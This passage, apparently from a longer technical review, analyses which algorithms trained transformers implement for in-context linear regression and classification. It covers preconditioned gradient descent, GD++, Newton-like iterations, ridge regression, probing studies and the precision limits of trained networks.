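$$\hat{y} = \underbrace{u^\top S A\, x_{\text{query}} + c\, r\, v^\top x_{\text{query}}}_{f} \;+\; \underbrace{c\, b^\top A\, x_{\text{query}} + (u^\top b)(v^\top x_{\text{query}})}_{g} .$$

Now flip the sign of the true weight vector. Since the training distribution is symmetric, $-w$ is exactly as likely as $w$. All the targets change sign, so $b$ does too, while $S$ and $r$ stay the same. In dataset A of the previous section, where the targets are 2 and −1, $b$ is $(1, -0.5)$ and $r$ is 2.5. With targets −2 and 1, $b$ is $(-1, 0.5)$ and $r$ is still 2.5. The flip therefore reverses $g$ and the correct answer $t = w^\top x_{\text{query}}$ but leaves $f$ alone. The average squared error over the two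 prompts is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(f + g - t)^2 + (f - g + t)^2\big] = f^2 + (g - t)^2 .$$

So $f$ can only add to the error, and the best layer has $f = 0$. If the query token also supplies a key and a value, only $S$ changes, and $S$ appears only in $f$. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma, 2023) uses the same symmetry as a key step in its proof.

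The two terms of $g$ combine into one:

$$\hat{y} = \Big( \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^N y_i x_i \Big)^{\!\top} B\, x_{\text{query}}, \qquad B = cA + u v^\top .$$

Setting $u$ and $v$ to zero removes $f$ with no drawback, because $cA$ alone can be any matrix. Only $B$ is then left for training to determine.

For any $B$, the layer performs one step of preconditioned gradient descent from $w = 0$. The gradient of the squared error there is $-b$, so an ordinary gradient step gives weights that are a multiple of $b$. Replacing the scalar step size with the matrix $B^\top$ gives the weights $B^\top b$, and their prediction at the query is the formula above.

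The best $B$ makes the fitted weights as close to the true ones as possible on average. For noiseless data $b = Sw$, and with $w$ drawn from a standard normal distribution the solution is $B = \mathbb{E}[S^2]^{-1}\, \mathbb{E}[S]$. When the inputs are normal with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, this becomes

$$B = \Big[ \Big(1 + \frac{1}{N}\Big) \Sigma + \frac{\operatorname{tr} \Sigma}{N}\, I \Big]^{-1} ,$$

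where the trace $\operatorname{tr} \Sigma$ is the sum of the variances.

If the inputs have the same variance in every direction, $\Sigma$ is a multiple of the identity and so is $B$, which gives plain gradient descent with one step size for all directions. Von Oswald and colleagues drew their inputs from a uniform distribution instead of a normal one, but a similar argument applies. Swapping two coordinates or reversing the sign of one leaves the input distribution unchanged, so the best $B$ must have equal entries on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

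### What the theorems prove

In *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023) asked which weights minimise the training error. They proved that for a single layer, with noiseless data and normally distributed inputs, the minimising weights contain the matrix $B$ given above.

Suppose there are two input dimensions with variances 9 and 1. As the prompt gets longer, $B$ approaches $\Sigma^{-1}$ and the step sizes approach $1/9$ and 1, which exactly offsets the difference in variance. With ten examples, the step sizes are smaller, about 0.09 and 0.48, because a short prompt gives an unreliable estimate of the input distribution. Ahn and colleagues compare the trace term to a regulariser, like the penalty in ridge regression, because the term has a stronger effect when data are scarce.

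Mahankali and colleagues allow noise in the targets. The best predictor is then ridge regression with a penalty equal to the noise variance, but this requires inverting a matrix computed from the prompt, which a single linear attention layer can't do. They prove that when the inputs have equal variance in every direction, any weights that minimize the training error make the layer perform one step of gradient descent, which is the closest it can get to ridge regression.

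The layer multiplies its weights together, so the training error is not a convex function of them, and training could stop before reaching the lowest possible error. Zhang and colleagues prove that training does reach it under gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps and an unlimited supply of prompts. They also prove that the product $cA$ converges to the matrix $B$ of Ahn and colleagues.

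The proof by Zhang and colleagues requires the blocks $u$ and $v$ to start at exactly zero, and shows that they stay zero throughout training. Half of the pattern in the construction is therefore present before training begins, and the theorem adds that $A$ and $c$ reach the right values. Zhang and colleagues leave other starting points for future work, but in the experiment by von Oswald and colleagues, every block started with small random values and the same pattern emerged.

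The theorems also show how limited the resulting algorithm is. Training fixes $B$ for one distribution of inputs, and the layer then uses the same $B$ for every prompt. If the inputs of a test prompt are all $k$ times as large as in training, the estimate $b$ grows by a factor of $k^2$. Zhang and colleagues calculate that on long prompts the layer then predicts $k^2$ times the correct value, or nine times the correct value when the inputs are tripled.

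Training on more varied prompts does not solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues also analysed prompts in which the variance of each input dimension is drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 1. Gradient flow again reaches the lowest possible error, but on long prompts the average prediction is only a third of the correct value, because no single matrix suits all the covariances.

Even when the input distribution stays the same, the length of the training prompts biases the layer's predictions, and longer test prompts don't remove the bias. With ten examples per training prompt, ten dimensions and unit variances, $B$ is the identity divided by 2.1. If a test prompt then contains a million examples, $b$ is almost exactly $w$, but the layer's prediction is still only 48% of the correct value.

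### Is it a preference for gradient descent?

Once $f$ is zero, the layer's output has the form $b^\top B\, x_{\text{query}}$, and every choice of $B$ counts as preconditioned gradient descent. If the trained layer implements gradient descent, this may therefore be due more to the form of linear attention than to training.

Another theorem by Mahankali and colleagues supports this. They replaced the linear target functions with nonlinear ones, such as neural networks of any depth with random weights. The layer with the lowest training error still takes one gradient step on a *linear* regression problem, and only the step size may change. Its method is therefore not adapted to the nonlinear data. They attribute this result to "the constraint imposed by the architecture".

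Von Oswald and colleagues note that the formula is also equivalent to kernel smoothing, which adds up the targets $y_i$ with weights that depend on how similar each $x_i$ is to the query. With $B = \Sigma^{-1}$, it is also least squares with the true covariance of the inputs in place of the one estimated from the prompt. These two descriptions and gradient descent fit the same weights equally well, so inspecting the weights cannot decide between them. They differ only when there is a further step, because gradient descent then corrects the remaining errors and smoothing does not. Von Oswald and colleagues prefer the gradient view for this reason, although it comes from deeper networks.

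Still, the experiment tested a prediction that could have failed. The construction came first, and it made a claim about numbers inside the network. In ten dimensions, $A$, $u$, $v$ and $c$ contain 121 entries, and the construction fixes all of them apart from the step size and the arbitrary rescaling. Training from small random weights produced that pattern before anyone had proved that it was optimal, and the runs with 128 prompts show that training can also end elsewhere. (The other entries of the two products do not affect the prediction. Their agreement with the construction counts for less, because it probably reflects how close to zero the weights were at the start.)

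However, the weights that von Oswald and colleagues first proposed, with identity matrices for keys and queries, are optimal only when the inputs vary equally in all directions. For other inputs, the theorems imply that training should find a different matrix, and so a different algorithm from plain gradient descent.

The experiment is therefore good evidence that the training claim holds for this layer and this task. It is weak evidence that training tends towards gradient descent in general, because the simpler hypothesis that training finds the most accurate function the layer can compute predicts the same result. Separating the two hypotheses requires a layer whose optimum is not the plain gradient step, such as a softmax attention layer.

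### Softmax layers

A single softmax head cannot match the error of a gradient step on the same regression task. When the scores $s_i$ are small, $e^{s_i}$ is approximately $1 + s_i$, so the head computes roughly what linear attention would, plus an unwanted average of all the values. A second head can subtract that average. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a layer with two heads, and it learned to do something close to this. The off-diagonal entries of the two heads' matrices nearly cancelled when added, leaving an almost diagonal matrix, as in the construction. The two-head layer came much closer to the accuracy of gradient descent than a single head had, but did not match it.

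For classification the outcome is different. Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax ≥ Linear*, whose hand-set weights for kernel gradient descent came up in the previous section, also trained layers to see whether they would find them. In their main experiment each prompt held 100 points on the unit sphere in five dimensions, twenty from each of five classes, and the class of a point depended on which of five hidden vectors was nearest. A linear layer learned to take an ordinary gradient step on the classification loss. A softmax layer mostly learned a step of kernel gradient descent, in which the scores for the classes are

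$$c_\eta \sum_{i=1}^n y_i\, \frac{e^{x_i^\top x_{\text{query}}/\sigma^2}}{\sum_j e^{x_j^\top x_{\text{query}}/\sigma^2}} .$$

Here $y_i$ is a vector with a 1 for the class of example $i$ and zeros elsewhere. The width $\sigma$ controls how near an example has to be to count, and $c_\eta$ controls how confident the answer is. With the best values of $\sigma$ and $c_\eta$, the formula closely matched the trained layer's loss, its uncertainty and the probability it gave to the correct class on individual prompts.

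The objection from the linear case applies here as well, since the formula largely reflects the form of softmax attention. But training the same architecture on the same kind of task can lead to more than one solution. Dragutinović and colleagues found that some of their trained layers attended to the examples farthest from the query and ruled out their classes, instead of using the more common strategy of attending to the nearest examples and copying their labels.

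Dragutinović and colleagues also asked which feature of the formula makes softmax better than linear attention on this task. They compared the full softmax layer with a version whose width was fixed at 1, and with kernel gradient descent that used the same step size for every prompt. Fixing the width removed most of the benefit. Fixing the step size left the accuracy almost unchanged but raised the loss, because the predictions were no longer more confident on easy prompts than on hard ones. Most of the gain in accuracy therefore comes from learning the width, which a linear layer doesn't have.

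The clearest case of training and architecture pulling apart comes from *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent*, which analyses a softmax layer with gradient descent as its teacher. The layer receives labelled examples, with $y_i = \pm 1$, and a current weight vector $\theta_0$. Its training target is the vector that one gradient step of size $\alpha$ would produce on the loss $L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i e^{-y_i \theta^\top x_i}$:

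$$\theta_{\text{teacher}} = \theta_0 + \frac{\alpha}{n} \sum_{i=1}^n e^{-y_i \theta_0^\top x_i}\, y_i x_i .$$

Starting from zero weights, training changes only two numbers, $C_1$ and $C_2$, and the layer's output is

$$\theta_1 = \theta_0 + C_1 \sum_{i=1}^n \frac{e^{-C_2\, y_i \theta_0^\top x_i}}{\sum_j e^{-C_2\, y_j \theta_0^\top x_j}}\, y_i x_i .$$

The paper proves that, given enough examples per prompt, $C_2$ converges to a value near 1. The layer's numerators are then almost the same as the teacher's, but the layer also divides them by their sum, which is $n$ times the loss. The layer thus learns the normalized gradient descent of the paper's construction, although no training target contained a normalized step.

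The paper concludes that transformers "are not merely algorithm imitators" and may discover mechanisms of their own. A plainer explanation is that training brought the layer as close to gradient descent as the softmax allowed. As the paper points out, a softmax head cannot copy the teacher exactly because it always divides by the sum of its exponentials. The learned step size fits this explanation. It converges to about $\alpha e^{s^2/2}$, where $s^2$ is the variance of the inputs. In high dimensions $e^{s^2/2}$ is approximately the loss at a random $\theta_0$, so multiplying by it offsets the softmax's division by the actual loss when that loss is typical. With $s = 1$ the typical loss is 1.65, and on a prompt with that loss the layer takes almost the same step as its teacher. On a prompt with a loss of 0.5, its step is about 3.3 times as long as the teacher's.

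## Which algorithm do deeper trained transformers resemble?

A single layer of linear attention can do little on this task except take one preconditioned gradient step. Deeper networks can do more, and after training, many of them predict about as well as least squares. Researchers have described them as running ridge regression, accelerated gradient descent or Newton's iteration. Several of these descriptions fit the same predictions because the algorithms reach the same answer, so evidence about how a network reaches that answer is more useful for telling them apart.

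### Matching the answers

Akyürek and colleagues trained softmax transformers of up to 16 layers on eight-dimensional prompts with 40 examples each. The best network had 16 layers, four heads and a width of 512. They compared its predictions with those of least squares, ridge regression, a single gradient step on all the examples, one pass of gradient descent through the examples, and an average over the three nearest neighbours.

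One measure of agreement was the squared prediction difference. The other compares fitted weights. For a fixed set of examples $D$, they collected a method's predictions $A(D)(x'_j)$ at many new inputs and fitted a linear function to them:

$$\hat{w}_A = \arg\min_w \sum_j \big( A(D)(x'_j) - w^\top x'_j \big)^2 .$$

The implicit linear weight difference between two methods is the average of $\lVert \hat{w}_{A_1} - \hat{w}_{A_2} \rVert^2$ over many sets of examples. It too depends only on the methods' outputs.

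On noiseless prompts, least squares was the closest match by both measures for almost any number of examples, with squared differences below 0.01. With fewer than eight examples, many linear functions fit the examples perfectly, and the network's predictions matched those of the one with the smallest weights.

Akyürek and colleagues then added noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to the targets and drew the true weights with variance $\tau^2$. The table gives the squared difference between the trained network's predictions and each method's, in units of $10^{-5}$, averaged over prompts with too few examples to determine the weights.

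| Method | $\sigma^2/\tau^2 = 0$ | 1/16 | 1/9 | 1/4 | 4/9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 1.3 | 13 | 40 | 151 | 413 |
| Ridge, penalty 1/16 | 11 | 3.3 | 11 | 82 | 292 |
| Ridge, penalty 1/9 | 35 | 9.7 | 3.9 | 45 | 215 |
| Ridge, penalty 1/4 | 169 | 86 | 44 | 3.3 | 68 |
| Ridge, penalty 4/9 | 483 | 309 | 221 | 75 | 6.1 |

In every column, the best match is ridge regression with a penalty equal to the noise ratio $\sigma^2/\tau^2$ (least squares is ridge regression with no penalty). At a ratio of 1/4, the next-best penalty gives a difference more than 13 times as large.

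The table clearly shows which function the network computes, but that function also has the lowest possible training error. When the weights and the noise are both normally distributed, the prediction with the smallest expected squared error averages the predictions of all weight vectors, weighted by their probability given the data. This average is exactly the ridge regression prediction with penalty $\sigma^2/\tau^2$. Any network that trains well enough will match it, whatever algorithm it uses.

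### One limit, many algorithms

The overlap between the methods is easy to see in the right coordinates. Let $S = X^\top X$, and take one of its eigenvectors, a direction in which $S$ simply multiplies by a number $s$, the eigenvalue. Along that direction, each method started from zero returns the least-squares coefficient times a factor:

$$\underbrace{1 - (1 - \eta s)^k}_{k \text{ gradient steps}}, \qquad \underbrace{1 - (1 - \alpha s^2)^{2^k}}_{k \text{ Newton iterations}}, \qquad \underbrace{\frac{s}{s + \lambda}}_{\text{ridge}} .$$

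Here $\eta$ is the step size, which includes the factor $1/N$, and Newton's iteration starts from $M_0 = \alpha S$. With $s = 0.5$ and $\eta = \alpha = 1$, ten gradient steps give a factor of 0.999 and five Newton iterations give 0.9999, so a network whose answer is right to two decimal places could be running either algorithm.

The match on short prompts does not distinguish the three methods either, because they all end up with the smallest weights that fit the examples. In directions the examples do not cover, $s$ and all three factors are zero, so each method leaves the weights there at zero.

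Akyürek and colleagues found that gradient descent fitted their large network worse than least squares, but they tested only a single step and a single pass over the examples. Neither test is evidence against gradient descent run to convergence, which gives the same solution as least squares.

The same caution applies to what they call algorithmic phase transitions. They trained networks of different depths on noiseless data and asked which method each resembled most. One-layer networks were closest to a single gradient step, but the fit was poor. Networks with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more were closest to least squares.

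Training may find different algorithms at different depths, or the two-layer to four-layer networks may run fewer steps of the same iterative algorithm that the deeper ones complete. The second reading is plausible because ridge regression is not the right answer on noiseless data, and its factor $s/(s+\lambda)$ has the same general shape as that of an iteration stopped early. Both are close to one where $s$ is large and well below one where $s$ is small. The comparison could not distinguish these readings because it included neither multi-step gradient descent nor Newton's iteration.

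### When plain gradient descent stopped fitting

The layer that von Oswald and colleagues set by hand can be stacked, so $K$ layers can take $K$ gradient steps. They trained linear-attention networks with several layers to see whether training also produces gradient descent, and it generally produced something better. A network that applied one layer twice had a lower error than two steps of gradient descent with a tuned step size, and a five-layer network with separate weights in each layer had a lower error than five steps. The networks matched gradient descent well early in training but later diverged from it.

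To account for the gap, von Oswald and colleagues introduced a variant called GD++, in which each layer changes the inputs as well as the targets:

$$x_j \leftarrow (I - \gamma S)\, x_j, \qquad y_j \leftarrow y_j - \eta \sum_{i=1}^N y_i\,(x_i^\top x_j) .$$

The target update is the gradient step from $w = 0$. The same attention head can also do the input update if its value matrix passes on the inputs as well. Setting $\gamma = 0$ reduces the algorithm to plain gradient descent.

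Changing the inputs helps on ill-conditioned data, where the largest eigenvalue of $S$ limits the step size and the error in the other directions shrinks slowly. The input update turns each eigenvalue $s$ into $s(1 - \gamma s)^2$, which reduces large eigenvalues much more than small ones. In one setting, with 25 examples per prompt, von Oswald and colleagues found eigenvalues between 0.097 and 7.7 and read $\gamma = 0.099$ off the weights of a trained network. By the formula, the updated eigenvalues lie between 0.095 and 1.5, so the condition number, the ratio of largest to smallest, falls from about 80 to 16.

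Repeating the update can reduce the error much faster than plain gradient descent. Suppose $S$ has eigenvalues 1 and 0.01, and each layer sets $\eta$ to the inverse of the current largest eigenvalue and $\gamma$ to $\eta/3$. The condition number then falls from 100 to 45, 20, 9.3, 4.4, 2.3, 1.4, 1.07 and 1.003. After nine layers, the error in the slow direction is 0.002% of its initial value. Nine steps of plain gradient descent with the best fixed step size would leave 84% of that error, and reducing it a thousandfold would take about 345 steps.

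The evidence that training finds GD++ is strongest for networks that repeat one layer. There, tuning two numbers was enough to make the predictions agree almost perfectly, the weight matrices had the extra diagonal entries that the input update requires, and averaging the trained and hand-set weights gave a network that worked equally well.

For the five-layer network with separate weights, von Oswald and colleagues had to tune $\eta$ and $\gamma$ in every layer to get a similar agreement. That is only ten numbers for thousands of prompts, so the agreement is not just curve-fitting. But averaging the weights now raised the error. They attributed this to the many ways of rescaling one layer and compensating in another, which their simple correction did not cover. Without a better correction, the evidence for the five-layer match is mainly that the outputs agree. GD++ was also devised after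 the fact to improve the fit, while the single-layer result was predicted in advance.

The networks resembled GD++ less as they became more like standard transformers. A 12-layer network with feed-forward blocks and four linear heads per layer still resembled it closely, but layer normalisation and softmax attention each weakened the match and made the networks less accurate than gradient descent.

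An extra layer does not always add a gradient step, either. When von Oswald and colleagues put inputs and targets in separate tokens, a two-layer network reached the error of one gradient step, not two. Shortly before its error dropped, the first layer's output at each token became sensitive to the next token but not to the others. This suggests that the first layer had learned to pair each input with its target, which left one layer for the regression. The researchers could not get this network to train with linear attention alone, so they used a softmax in the first layer.

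### Progress from layer to layer

Fu and colleagues proposed a different description, based on a network much more like a language model. It had 12 layers with eight softmax heads each and was trained on the 20-dimensional task of Garg and colleagues. They examined how fast the answer improves with depth, not just the final answer. To do this, they froze the trained network, fitted a new linear readout to each layer and treated its output as that layer's prediction. For each layer, they then found the number of Newton iterations and the number of gradient steps that gave errors most similar to the layer's own on the same prompts.

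From layer 3 to layer 9, each additional layer corresponded to about three more Newton iterations. The number of gradient steps needed to match a layer grew exponentially, and some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of steps. The last few layers had essentially reached the least-squares solution, which every method converges to.

A harder dataset widened the gap. Fu and colleagues gave half of the input directions a variance of 100 and the other half a variance of 1, and chose the directions at random for each prompt so that no fixed preconditioner could help. The network did about as well as 21 Newton iterations, just as it had on the easy data. Gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps, far more than twelve layers can take at one step per layer.

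This is good evidence against plain gradient descent. It is much weaker evidence for Newton's iteration in particular, because the comparison measures the rate of convergence, and several algorithms converge at similar rates. Fu and colleagues found the same linear pattern with BFGS, which estimates curvature from successive gradients. They therefore claim only that the network approximates *some* second-order method, meaning one that uses the curvature of the error as well as its slope. Conjugate gradient and a memory-limited form of BFGS, which use less curvature information, converged more slowly than the network.

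Their experiments also show how a match can mislead. They trained an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads its input one token at a time and keeps a running memory. Its errors at each prompt length most resembled those of five iterations of Newton's method. But when they tested it on examples it had already seen, it was more accurate on recent ones than on early ones, while five Newton iterations were equally accurate on both. On this test the LSTM looked more like gradient descent on one example at a time.

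The dispute between GD++ and Newton turned out to be smaller than it first appeared. Vladymyrov, Sandler and colleagues (2024), in *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners*, proved that GD++ is itself a second-order method. With suitable values of $\eta$ and $\gamma$, it reaches an error of $\epsilon$ in a number of layers that grows only as

$$\log \kappa + \log\log(1/\epsilon),$$

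where $\kappa$ is the condition number. Newton's iteration has the same rate. Fu and colleagues cite this result in a later version of their paper and count it as support for their own claim.

Powers of $S$ help explain the result. Each plain gradient step multiplies by $S$ once more, so $k$ steps involve powers up to about $k$. Newton's iteration roughly doubles the highest power at each step. In GD++, a layer works on inputs that earlier layers have already multiplied by $S$, and the matrix it works with, $S(I - \gamma S)^2$, contains the cube of the previous one, so the highest power also grows exponentially with depth. The experiments rule out one ordinary gradient step per layer, but whether to call the learned algorithm gradient descent on improving data or approximate matrix inversion is mostly a matter of taste.

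### Training data and the choice of algorithm

Linear attention does not always learn GD++. Vladymyrov and colleagues studied layers whose weight matrices are diagonal, with the same value for every input dimension. Such a layer has only four parameters, which control the flow of information from inputs to inputs, inputs to targets, targets to inputs and targets to targets. GD++ uses the first two and sets the other two to zero.

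They then trained networks on prompts whose noise level varied from one prompt to the next, so that the ideal ridge penalty varied too. The trained networks had lower error than GD++, which behaved like ridge regression with one compromise penalty for all prompts. Part of the improvement came from the target-to-target term. It multiplies every target by

$$1 + \omega \sum_{i} y_i^2 ,$$

and with a negative $\omega$ this shrinks the targets more when they are large. Noise makes targets larger on average, and ridge regression calls for more shrinkage when there is more noise, so the term acts as a crude adjustment to the noise level. Vladymyrov and colleagues also found a term that resembles momentum, in which an update carries over part of the previous one. Restricting the matrices to be diagonal barely changed the error.

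Another of their theorems shows that in any linear transformer, with any weights and any number of layers, the prediction has the form $\langle w, x_{\text{query}} \rangle$ for some $w$ that depends on the examples. The theorem assumes, as the constructions do, that the query supplies no keys or values. Finding an implied weight vector in a trained linear transformer is therefore not evidence about what training did, because an untrained one has it too.

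### Counting layers

A network with a fixed number of layers can perform only a limited number of sequential operations, which rules out some algorithms without any experiment.

The ridge regression construction of Akyürek and colleagues uses fourteen one-layer operations per example, so its depth grows with the number of examples. The updates have to run in sequence, since each starts from the inverse that the previous one produced. Different positions in the prompt can't share the work within one layer either, because attention has access only to the outputs of earlier layers. Forty examples would therefore take 560 layers, whereas their trained network had 16.

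A more generous count does not change the conclusion. Some of the fourteen operations, such as writing down the starting matrix and computing the final prediction, happen only once. Updating the inverse takes about eight operations per example, so 16 layers could process two examples. The trained network matched least squares on prompts with many more than two. The gradient descent construction from the same paper needs nine operations per example, so it has the same problem.

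So the trained network is too shallow to be running either stacked construction literally. Akyürek and colleagues present their theorems as single steps that stack into longer algorithms, and add that "it is these iterative algorithms that capture the behavior of real learners". For ridge regression, this is a fair description of the network's behaviour, but not of the steps inside it.

The count does not rule out ridge regression by another method, such as GD++ or Newton's iteration, which process all the examples in parallel and so need a depth that does not grow with the length of the prompt. At least for short prompts, it also does not rule out a heavily compressed version of the one-by-one method that uses a single layer per example. Nobody has built such a version, but the theorems do not exclude it.

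Width provides a second check. The stored inverse takes up 64 entries in eight dimensions and 256 in sixteen, but Akyürek and colleagues found that networks with widths of only 16 and 32, respectively, already behaved much like ridge regression. In 20 dimensions, where the inverse has 400 entries, Fu and colleagues found that a width of 32 was enough to imitate least squares. These narrow networks must be using a method that needs less storage.

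The construction by Fu and colleagues also needs more layers than the trained network has. It would need 29 layers to run the 21 iterations that their 12-layer network matched. If the trained network does run Newton's iteration, it fits about three iterations into a layer, while the construction fits only one.

### Reading the activations

Akyürek and colleagues also looked for traces of an algorithm inside a network trained on four-dimensional problems. They trained small models, called probes, to recover either the moment vector $X^\top y$ or the least-squares weights $\hat{w}_{\text{OLS}}$ from the activations of one layer. Each probe learned which positions in the prompt to read, then applied either a linear map or a small two-layer network.

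Probes could recover both quantities from the deeper layers but not from the input. The moment vector became readable around layer 7 and the weights around layer 12, the order in which one would compute them by hand. As a control, Akyürek and colleagues trained another transformer on prompts in which every function had the same weights, so it had nothing to learn from the examples. Probes recovered the moments significantly less well from that network, which makes it unlikely that the probes were doing all the computation themselves.

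The probes read mainly from the position of the latest target, and with four or more examples they spread over the later targets. At those positions the network has not yet seen the next query, so information about the fitted weights is available before there is anything to predict. This is also true of the constructions that store a weight vector, unlike the von Oswald construction, which never stores one.

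But the probes do not distinguish the candidate algorithms. Gradient descent from zero, ridge regression and Newton's iteration all use $X^\top y$, and all end close to $\hat{w}_{\text{OLS}}$. Probing for a quantity specific to one method, such as the partly updated inverse in the Sherman–Morrison formula, would have distinguished them better. The two-layer probes also did clearly better than the linear ones, so the network stores these quantities in some nonlinear form, whereas the constructions store them directly as vector entries.

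A successful probe shows that information is present, but the network may never use it. The readouts that Fu and colleagues fitted to each layer have the same limitation. They show that increasingly accurate predictions could be read from successive layers, but the network itself has a readout only at the end.

### From weights to an update rule

The most direct analysis of a trained multi-layer network comes from Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms*. Their task was to fill in the missing block of a matrix

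$$\begin{pmatrix} A & C \\ B & D \end{pmatrix},$$

where the network sees $A$, $B$ and $C$ and has to predict $D$. If the rows of $A$ are inputs, $C$ holds their targets and $B$ is a query, this is in-context regression. The matrices were 20 by 20, with a missing block of 2 by 2 and a condition number of around 1,000.

Lutz and colleagues simplified the trained weights step by step and checked that performance held up. Cutting the number of heads per layer from eight to one had little effect. After simplification, the products of the weight matrices were almost diagonal, with three numbers per layer. These numbers also followed a pattern, with each layer's step sizes equal to a constant (about 1 for the input update and 1.9 for the target update) divided by the typical squared norm of $A$ at that layer. They call the resulting two-line rule EAGLE. For a single query and a single output, it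 is the same update as GD++.

This analysis reduces much of the earlier concern about free parameters because it describes all the layers with two constants and a scaling rule, while Von Oswald and colleagues tuned ten numbers to match a five-layer network. Lutz and colleagues also compared the full set of activations after each layer with the state of the extracted algorithm. The mean squared difference per entry never exceeded $6 \times 10^{-4}$. This is small compared with the mean square of the starting matrix's entries, which is roughly 0.1 given how they generated the data. But the update shrinks many entries, so the relative error may be larger in later layers.

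They repeated the experiment with attention restricted to a few dimensions, and again with the data split between several machines that could exchange only limited information. The networks learned the same rule each time, apart from the changes that the restrictions forced. So there is good evidence that training linear attention on noiseless or mildly noisy data can produce GD++. These networks have no softmax and no feed-forward blocks, so we can't infer from this result which algorithm the networks of Akyürek and colleagues or Fu and colleagues use.

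### One architecture, several solutions

Two papers from 2026 give reason to doubt that each architecture learns only one algorithm. Both test whether training finds Hagiwara's two-layer constructions for a single input variable, which use layer normalisation to divide by the variance $V$ of the inputs.

Hagiwara's *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task*, from July, trained ten networks of exactly the constructed size, with a penalty on the absolute size of the input and output weights. The training targets were least-squares predictions, which give more direct guidance than the noisy values that most experiments use. If a network divides by $V$ as in the construction, $1/V$ should correlate strongly across prompts with the inverse of the standard deviation inside its layer normalisation.

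The correlation was above 0.9 in only two of the ten runs. In one of those, a single entry of the final layer almost reproduced the least-squares answer, with a correlation of 0.994 in absolute value. The other entries made further corrections that the construction does not contain, so Hagiwara concludes that this network mainly used the closed form. The most accurate of the ten had a correlation of 0.51, and another with nearly the same accuracy had 0.10. Hagiwara infers that a network of this size can compute the answer by some other method, but does not identify the method.

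The November follow-up, with the masked construction, produced a closer match. This time the most accurate run was one of the two with a correlation above 0.9. Hagiwara regressed that run's output on ten candidate terms and got coefficients within 0.003 of 1, 1 and −1 for the three terms of the least-squares formula, and nearly zero for the other seven. On its own, this result only confirms that the network had learned its training target.

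Splitting the output into the part from the query position and the part from the example positions revealed more. Each part contained sizeable terms that are not in the formula. For instance, the term $\bar{y}/V$ had a coefficient of 0.722 in one part and −0.720 in the other, so the two nearly cancelled. The construction has no such terms and takes its output from the query position alone. Hagiwara explains the difference by noting that many sets of weights in linear attention give the same output, and otherwise considers the construction valid.

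That conclusion seems reasonable for the division by $V$ in this run, but the other eight runs with weaker correlations remain unexplained. Hagiwara suggests that the closed form may appear because a two-layer network is too shallow to perform enough gradient steps, and that a larger network might learn gradient descent instead.

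## Are trained transformers as accurate and as general as the algorithms they resemble?

Most of the comparisons so far used prompts like those in training, and counted two methods as equal when their answers were close. But given enough noiseless examples, least squares recovers the true weights exactly, and it does so for inputs of any size and in any direction. A transformer that ran least squares, or gradient descent until it converged, would have both properties. In experiments published in 2025, trained transformers had neither. It is less clear whether they run a cruder version of such an algorithm, fitted to their training data.

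### How far the error falls

In *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*, Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025) judged transformers by the standard of numerical analysis, in which an algorithm should be accurate to the machine's rounding error. In the 32-bit arithmetic they used, that means a mean squared error of about $10^{-14}$. They trained transformers with up to 64 layers on noiseless problems with five unknown weights and 20 examples, more than enough to determine the weights.

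At first, adding layers reduced the error faster than adding steps of gradient descent, as Fu and colleagues had also found. But the gains soon shrank. Networks with 32 and 64 layers were almost equally accurate, and the transformers' lowest error was about $10^{-8}$. Gradient descent kept improving until it reached the limit of numerical precision, at an error almost a million times smaller.

Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025), in *Transformers Don’t In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, found a similar gap in 20 dimensions. Once the prompt held enough examples to determine the weights, the transformer's error was several orders of magnitude higher than that of least squares. They conclude that transformers do not emulate least squares even on familiar prompts. The gap rules out exact least squares, but it is weak evidence against ridge regression, because their ridge regression baseline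 was also several orders of magnitude less accurate than least squares.

Liu and colleagues go further and infer from the plateau that transformers are not learning standard algorithms such as gradient descent. That doesn't follow. Suppose each layer performs one step of an algorithm that multiplies the error $e$ by some $\rho < 1$, but also makes a small arithmetic mistake $\delta$:

$$e_{k+1} = \rho\, e_k + \delta .$$

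The error then settles at $\delta/(1-\rho)$, and more layers don't reduce it further. If $\rho = 1/2$ and $\delta = 0.00005$, the error settles at 0.0001, so the squared error is $10^{-8}$. An iterative algorithm with slightly imprecise steps would therefore produce the same kind of plateau.

### Where the precision goes

Gradient descent and Newton's method can be broken down into copying, fixed linear maps and multiplication, much like the mov, aff and mul operations of Akyürek and colleagues. Liu and colleagues trained small transformers on each operation separately. Two layers were enough for an error of $10^{-8}$ on copying and linear maps. On multiplication, even eight layers reached only $10^{-6}$, and extra heads or width helped little.

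They also prove that a single softmax attention head cannot square its inputs exactly for all inputs. The head's output is an average of values that are linear in the inputs. If the inputs become ten times as large, the output can grow about tenfold at most, but the squares of the inputs grow a hundredfold.

The theorem does not cover the feed-forward block, so it leaves open whether a whole transformer layer can multiply accurately over a limited range. Akyürek and colleagues' construction, whose weights are set by hand, multiplies in that block by using the curvature of GeLU near zero. In 32-bit arithmetic, shrinking the inputs improves this approximation but increases the relative rounding error. The best compromise leaves a relative error of roughly 0.003%, or about $10^{-9}$ when squared, which is well above machine precision.

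Other architectures have multiplication built in. Liu and colleagues studied one called BaseConv, which mixes positions with a learned convolution and then multiplies the result entrywise by another linear function of the input. They set its weights by hand to run gradient descent, and a 100-layer network reached an error of $10^{-13}$. When they trained this architecture on regression prompts in the standard way, the error stopped at about $10^{-5}$, which is a hundred million times larger and no better than that of a standard transformer.

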